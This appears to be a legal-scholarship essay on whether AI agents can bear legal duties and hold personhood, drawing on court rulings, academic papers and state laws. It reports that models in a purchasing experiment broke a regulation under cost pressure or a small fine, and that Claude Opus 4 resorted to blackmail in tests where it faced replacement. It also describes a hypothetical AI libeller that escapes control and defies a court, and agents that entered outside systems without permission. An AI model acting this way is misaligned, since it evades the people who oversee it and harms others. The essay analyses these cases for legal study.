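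No particular failure rate would show that an agent cannot bear duties. Humans break the law often, and a hotel owner who cheats on her taxes every year still owes them. Martin's questions are only about whether the agent can keep the duty, so a model that complied in 34 per cent of runs would pass. A more informative test is whether the rule changes what the agent does. In the toner experiment, the uncertified vendors were better in every other respect, so a model that chose a certified one was almost certainly responding to the rule. By that measure, all twelve models showed some ability to follow the rule.

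The failure rate matters much more to someone deciding whether to give an agent a purchasing account. If thousands of clients used one model to place a million orders a day, and it broke a rule in 0.8 per cent of those orders, it would commit 8,000 breaches a day. Copies of a model are also likely to fail in the same circumstances, whereas a hundred human buyers would probably react differently to a small fine. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and consider core criminal and constitutional law much more important than niche rules. A fair comparison with people would need human buyers facing the same vendors and pressures, but Okamoto and colleagues tested only models.

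### Ehrett's case against AI personhood

The lawyer John Ehrett uses the chimpanzee rulings as precedent against AI personhood in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank. He observes that large language models seem to have many of the traits the Nonhuman Rights Project claimed for Tommy and Kiko. They appear to have a sense of themselves, they communicate, and they have something like a morality and high cognitive ability. In 2017, Webber did not think such abilities were enough for personhood. Ehrett applies the same logic to AI because he finds it "profoundly unclear" how an AI system could bear duties or suffer consequences for misconduct.

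This is his answer to people who think AI systems resemble intelligent animals. He himself thinks they are tools that predict words from context without understanding them. On that view, when the hotel's agent causes harm, courts should apply ordinary product liability law to the companies responsible. He also warns that personhood for AI would help developers escape liability, and that tying personhood to cognitive performance would harm people with intellectual disabilities. A judge could therefore reject AI personhood without first deciding whether AI systems are tools or resemble intelligent animals.

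The precedent is weaker than Ehrett suggests. Webber's remarks about duties were probably dicta, and they relied partly on a chimpanzee being unfit to stand trial. The hotel's agent could explain a charge of fraud and help to draft a defence, so a judge would need new findings about AI. The doubt about consequences applies better to AI because it doesn't depend on what the agent understands. Ehrett ends by endorsing Cupp's view that personhood comes from belonging to the human community, which would exclude the agent however well it understood the law.

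His claim about prediction describes how a model produces text, but does not settle whether the model can apply a statute. One could test this by changing the regulation and checking whether the agent's orders change correctly, including in situations the regulation doesn't mention. His scepticism about models' written reasoning is harder to answer. He cites research disputing that this text records real thought. If he is right, a model that mentions a rule before breaking it may not have weighed the rule, and a court should hesitate to infer intent from what an agent writes. O'Keefe and colleagues also urge some caution about such evidence.

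### Following a rule and recognising an obligation

Even if the hotel's agent never broke a rule, a critic could say that it only matches its orders to the regulation, as a thermostat matches a room's temperature to a setting. Cupp's distinction between a sense of responsibility and legal accountability raises a different problem, since this critic doubts whether the agent has any sense of responsibility. As *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes, agents "will behaviorally either comply with or violate law" whatever their legal status. An agent can comply in this way without thinking that it ought to.

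The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone who takes the "internal point of view" treats a rule as a standard and uses it to criticise themselves and others. Oliver Wendell Holmes had earlier imagined a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what the courts might do to him. O'Keefe and colleagues call the AI version an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its client when it expects to get away with it. Gemini 3 Flash behaved rather like a henchman once it knew the fine was small. The five models that ignored the small fine behaved as if the rule were binding, but training could produce that behaviour whether or not the models recognised an obligation.

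Hart thought a legal system needs officials who take the internal point of view and accept its basic rules, but that ordinary people may obey for any reason. A driver who stops at red lights only because she fears a fine still has a duty to stop. Someone can therefore have a legal duty without recognising it as an obligation, so the critic's objection does not show that the agent is incapable of legal duties.

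The objection is stronger against the claim that an agent can submit to societal responsibilities, because submitting involves acceptance as well as compliance. If acceptance requires an inner sense of being bound, nobody knows how to show that an AI agent has it. But the habitual burglar may lack it too, and he is still a person. Judges would have to rely on the group reading to exclude the agent on this ground but not the burglar.

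Corporations owe legal duties even though they don't feel obligation either. O'Keefe and colleagues note that courts attribute intentions to companies despite philosophical objections, and that defenders of the practice say it helps distinguish blameworthy companies from blameless ones. One reply is that companies depend on people to carry out their duties, and corporate law gives this some support. Directors who deliberately make their company break the law breach their own duty of good faith, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by others in the company.

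The hotel's owner could do the same for the agent by checking its orders, but much of the reason for using an agent is to avoid checking them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose building agents that are disposed to obey the law. In the toner experiment, the models often stopped following the regulation when a manager asked them to save money. Adding company policies to their instructions made this less common but did not eliminate it.

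## Whether an AI agent can be held to account when it breaks the law

If the hotel's agent breaks the law, the victim can sue the hotel. Martin imagines a case where there is no such business to sue. An AI persuades a court that it understands the right to free speech and the duty not to libel people, and the court grants it legal personality with that right. The AI runs on a network of computers around the world and keeps its money in cryptocurrency that only it can unlock. It later libels someone, and a judge orders it to pay the victim $100, but it refuses and goes on publishing.

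This AI satisfies Martin's conditions for understanding and keeping duties. He requires only the capacity to comply, and the AI knows what libel is and could stop publishing it whenever it chose. But the sheriff can't break Bitcoin's encryption to collect $100, and there is no single machine to unplug. Martin calls this the enforcement gap. Fining the developer might not close the gap, because the developer may have lost control of the AI, which could still be publishing libel long after the developer went bankrupt.

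He therefore adds the condition that an entity can claim a right only if a court or the police could impose the appropriate penalty on it for breaking the matching duty. An entity's ability to meet this condition can change. An AI that lived on one server and could not copy itself might claim a fairly broad set of rights, then lose some of them when an upgrade let it spread across a network. It might regain them by returning to a single server, if it could prove that it had never copied itself. Better police technology or a treaty on distributed computing could also enable the authorities to penalize the AI.

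The AI libeller fails this condition less clearly than Martin thinks. He defines a court's capacity as broadly as an AI's, and governments could, at least in principle, agree to shut down the computers the AI runs on. Martin objects that nobody should need an international crackdown for every minor offence, but this is an objection to the effort involved. A better condition would be that a court could impose the penalty with effort proportionate to the wrong. The same AI might then be answerable for wrecking a power grid but not for a $100 libel.

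Withholding the right also does not stop the libel, because an AI without legal personality can publish just as easily, and the victim still gets no money. Martin's condition keeps courts from granting rights that come with unenforceable duties, but it would change an AI's behaviour only if the AI wanted those rights enough to make the duties enforceable against it.

### What Tommy's judges meant by "accountable"

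Martin argues that he has only made explicit what the courts already required, citing Peters's phrase "held legally accountable" and a similar line in DiFiore's opinion. The wording fits Martin's condition, but the facts of Tommy's case do not. Tommy lacked the ability to answer for what he did. Peters can't have meant that nobody could impose anything on him, because he was already in captivity. The AI libeller could read the complaint, file a defence and understand why it lost, but the court cannot impose anything on it.

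A judge who used the 2014 ruling against the libeller would therefore be applying "accountable" to a problem that Peters never considered. The word would fit naturally, since answering to a court usually means that the court can do something to you. But some humans are also beyond a court's reach. Suppose a man defames his neighbour, converts his savings to Bitcoin and moves to a country that won't extradite him or enforce a foreign judgment. He is still a legal person, and the neighbour can win a judgment and wait for him to come home. Martin writes that nobody has ever doubted that enforcing consequences against human beings is feasible, which overlooks such cases. A defender of the group reading could say that the man is accountable because courts can generally punish humans. On the individual reading, he would fail Martin's condition until he returned.

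Courts can put pressure on most human debtors because they can jail them. A judge can't break the encryption on a man's Bitcoin, but can jail him for contempt until he gives up the password. Martin similarly argues that an injunction has force only because a court can fine or imprison anyone who disobeys it. He mentions Kim Davis, a county clerk who spent five days in jail for refusing to issue marriage licences. A judge can't threaten the AI libeller with either punishment.

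### An entity that owns nothing

Many legal scholars worry less about an AI escaping its makers' control than about the makers using it to avoid liability. If the hotel's agent were a legal person and cheated a supplier out of $40,000, the hotel might tell the supplier to sue the agent, which has no money. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose manufacturer argues that the car itself should pay damages, which would be "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". He draws here on Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that powerful people could exploit legal personhood for machines. That year, the European Parliament had suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

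Chesterman thinks most legal systems could recognize an AI as a legal person, but none has to, and none should for now. He would instead require companies to keep their AI systems traceable, oversee them strictly and set money aside to cover possible harm.

Contrary to the objection, making an AI agent a legal person need not release the people behind it from liability. A hotel porter is a legal person, and the hotel is still liable if he carelessly drops a trunk on a guest's foot while working. Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, but a legislature could leave out that protection when it created AI persons. It might not do so, since AI companies would have an obvious reason to lobby for the protection.

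Nadia Banteka, a law professor whose work Martin discusses, noticed a further problem with incentives. Many scholars would give an AI more rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous. If personhood shields developers from lawsuits, they would then get the most protection for releasing their most autonomous systems and have less reason to test them. Banteka would instead give more autonomous systems fewer rights and duties. Martin replies that under his scheme, developers who wanted the shield would have to build an AI that courts could restrain. That is a better incentive than the one Banteka criticises, but developers would still gain protection from lawsuits.

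### Giving an AI something to lose

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for somebody else's benefit. One objection was that it could not compensate the beneficiaries if it managed the property badly, and he answered that it could be insured. Martin makes a similar proposal, comparing AI agents to drivers, who often have to buy a minimum amount of insurance. An agent could also leave money in escrow, where a court could reach it.

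Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, argues that developers might set aside too little money for an AI to compensate its victims, because nobody yet knows how much harm AI can do. She thinks victims would do better to sue the developer, which certainly has more money than it has allotted to its AI. Others have suggested that courts could "pierce the veil" of an AI person and make the developer pay, as they sometimes make a company's owners pay. Kalantry replies that courts rarely do this even with companies.

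Her argument against personhood is strong if personhood would replace the developer's liability, but much weaker if victims can sue both the agent and the developer. Insurance would at least pay the libel victim her $100. It might also put some pressure on the agent, because an insurer that kept paying claims would raise the premium or cancel the policy, and an agent that needed cover to do business would have to stop. But this works only on an agent that wants to do business lawfully, which the libeller doesn't.

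In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for certain wrongs. Their concern is conflict between humans and capable AI systems with different goals, a much larger problem than unpaid court judgments. If humans can shut such a system down at any time and it has no lawful way to pursue its goals, each side may see an advantage in striking first. If the AI could own things and trade, it and its human partners would have future gains to protect, which would give both a reason to avoid conflict.

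The libeller already has money that nobody can take, so owning property is not enough to make an AI accountable. Unlike Bitcoin, a warehouse or a bank account is worth having largely because courts protect the owner's claim, and a court that protects property can also seize it. An AI that wanted a warehouse would have to come within reach of the law to get one. It might still hide the rest of its savings, and an agent built to finish a single task might not care about owning anything.

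Like Kurki, Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) as a set of separable parts, which a society can assign to solve particular problems. A legislature could, for example, create an entity for courts to sanction when an AI breaks a contract, without deciding whether the AI is conscious. Maritime law has long done something like this with ships. A creditor can sue the ship itself, and a court can hold it in port and sell it, which helps when the owner is abroad. But this works only if the ship comes into port. For AI agents, a government would need some equivalent, such as refusing to let an agent open a bank account until somebody has registered it and paid a deposit.

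### Punishing software

Some scholars would go beyond compensation and put robots on trial. Chesterman notes proposals to punish them by reprogramming them or, in extreme cases, destroying them. Either might prevent further harm, but it is less clear that either counts as punishment, since engineers also reprogram faulty products and recalls are not considered punishment.

Copying makes it harder to hold an AI to account. If the police delete one copy of the libeller, another copy with the same memories and habits can carry on. Martin considers an AI that breaks a contract and is then duplicated, so that nobody can tell which version signed. He would assign the debt to whichever copy controls the assets that justified letting the AI sign contracts. This makes sense for a debt, because the creditor wants the money and may not care who pays it, but it doesn't work for a crime, because the copy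 without the assets is just as likely to offend again and there is as much reason to regard it as the offender.

A threat can deter an AI only if the AI takes it into account, and there is some evidence that models do. Several models in the toner experiment responded to the small fine and unlikely audit, although the company would have paid the fine. Martin cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was about to be replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means of surviving, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but resorted to blackmail when the scenario left it no other way. A model like that might respond to a threat of deletion, though perhaps by trying to escape it. Martin suggests that giving such models an advocate, or some way to object, could make them less dangerous.

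Martin also points out that someone could build an AI that does not care what happens to it and use it to commit a crime. Threatening that AI would be useless, so the law would have to deter its maker. To make disposable copies expensive, Martin considers treating new AI systems as minors for eighteen years, with their creators responsible for looking after them. Given how quickly companies replace their models, most would be obsolete before they turned eighteen, so the guardianship would in effect be permanent.

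### Who answers now

During 2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission, in some cases during security tests. US and European authorities directed their inquiries at the companies. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The European Commission asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

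Unlike the libel example, each of these cases involves a known company with money and an address. The difficulty is deciding which rules the company broke. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission might be unable to penalise the company under the Act, even though it could easily collect a fine.

According to Kalantry, California recently barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that they are not liable because their AI acted autonomously. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

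### States that rule out AI personhood

Some American legislatures have made the duty-bearing test irrelevant to AI by denying AI personhood outright. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the first two such laws. Under Idaho's law, which took effect in July 2022, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The first draft covered "animals", which would have included people. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, corrected this and added a sentence to protect corporations.

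Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which governmental entities "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, plants, land, the weather and many other things. The ban covers the courts and the legislature, although a later legislature could repeal it.

Neither law depends on what an AI can do. When Kalantry asked Nichols for her reasons, Nichols mentioned "individual accountability" but also natural rights that come from "the Creator—not algorithms". Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told the legislature that a person is a human being. Kalantry also opposes AI personhood for now, but points out that this reasoning cannot explain why both states treat corporations as persons.

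Liebman notes that the Utah law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. A Utah judge who read this definition literally might be unable to enter even the $100 judgment against the libeller, since that would recognise an obligation. The law could also obstruct the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to give AI agents duties without rights. As with the dictionary definition in Tommy's case, the law's effect might depend largely on whether "and" means that personhood requires both rights and obligations.

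The Nonhuman Rights Project sued to overturn the Utah law in January 2025. It accepted that legislatures can change the common law, but argued that Utah's had taken over the work of judges by forbidding them to consider the question (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). Davis (2025), in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, stressed that the suit did not ask the court to recognise any nonhuman rights. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. Liebman reports that the trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 on justiciability grounds, meaning that it was not a dispute the court could properly decide. The dismissal left the law in place without settling whether it is constitutional.

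At least four states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). But a ban on AI personhood may not stop an AI from acting through a company. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a business entity run entirely by an AI agent, which would give the agent many of a corporation's rights in practice.

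The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prevent this by barring AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. It would also deny them "the status of person or any form of legal personhood" and bar them from marrying or owning property. Under another clause, "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void". Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts should blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for passing AI rules.

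If Ohio passed the bill, the libel victim would have to sue a person or a company. The obvious defendant would be the developer, because the bill's definition of an "owner" includes whoever creates an AI system. The developer could object that the bill makes owners responsible for an AI they "directed or employed", and that the company had done neither since losing control of the AI. The AI's cryptocurrency would legally belong to whoever was responsible for developing or running it, but that person might not have the password either.
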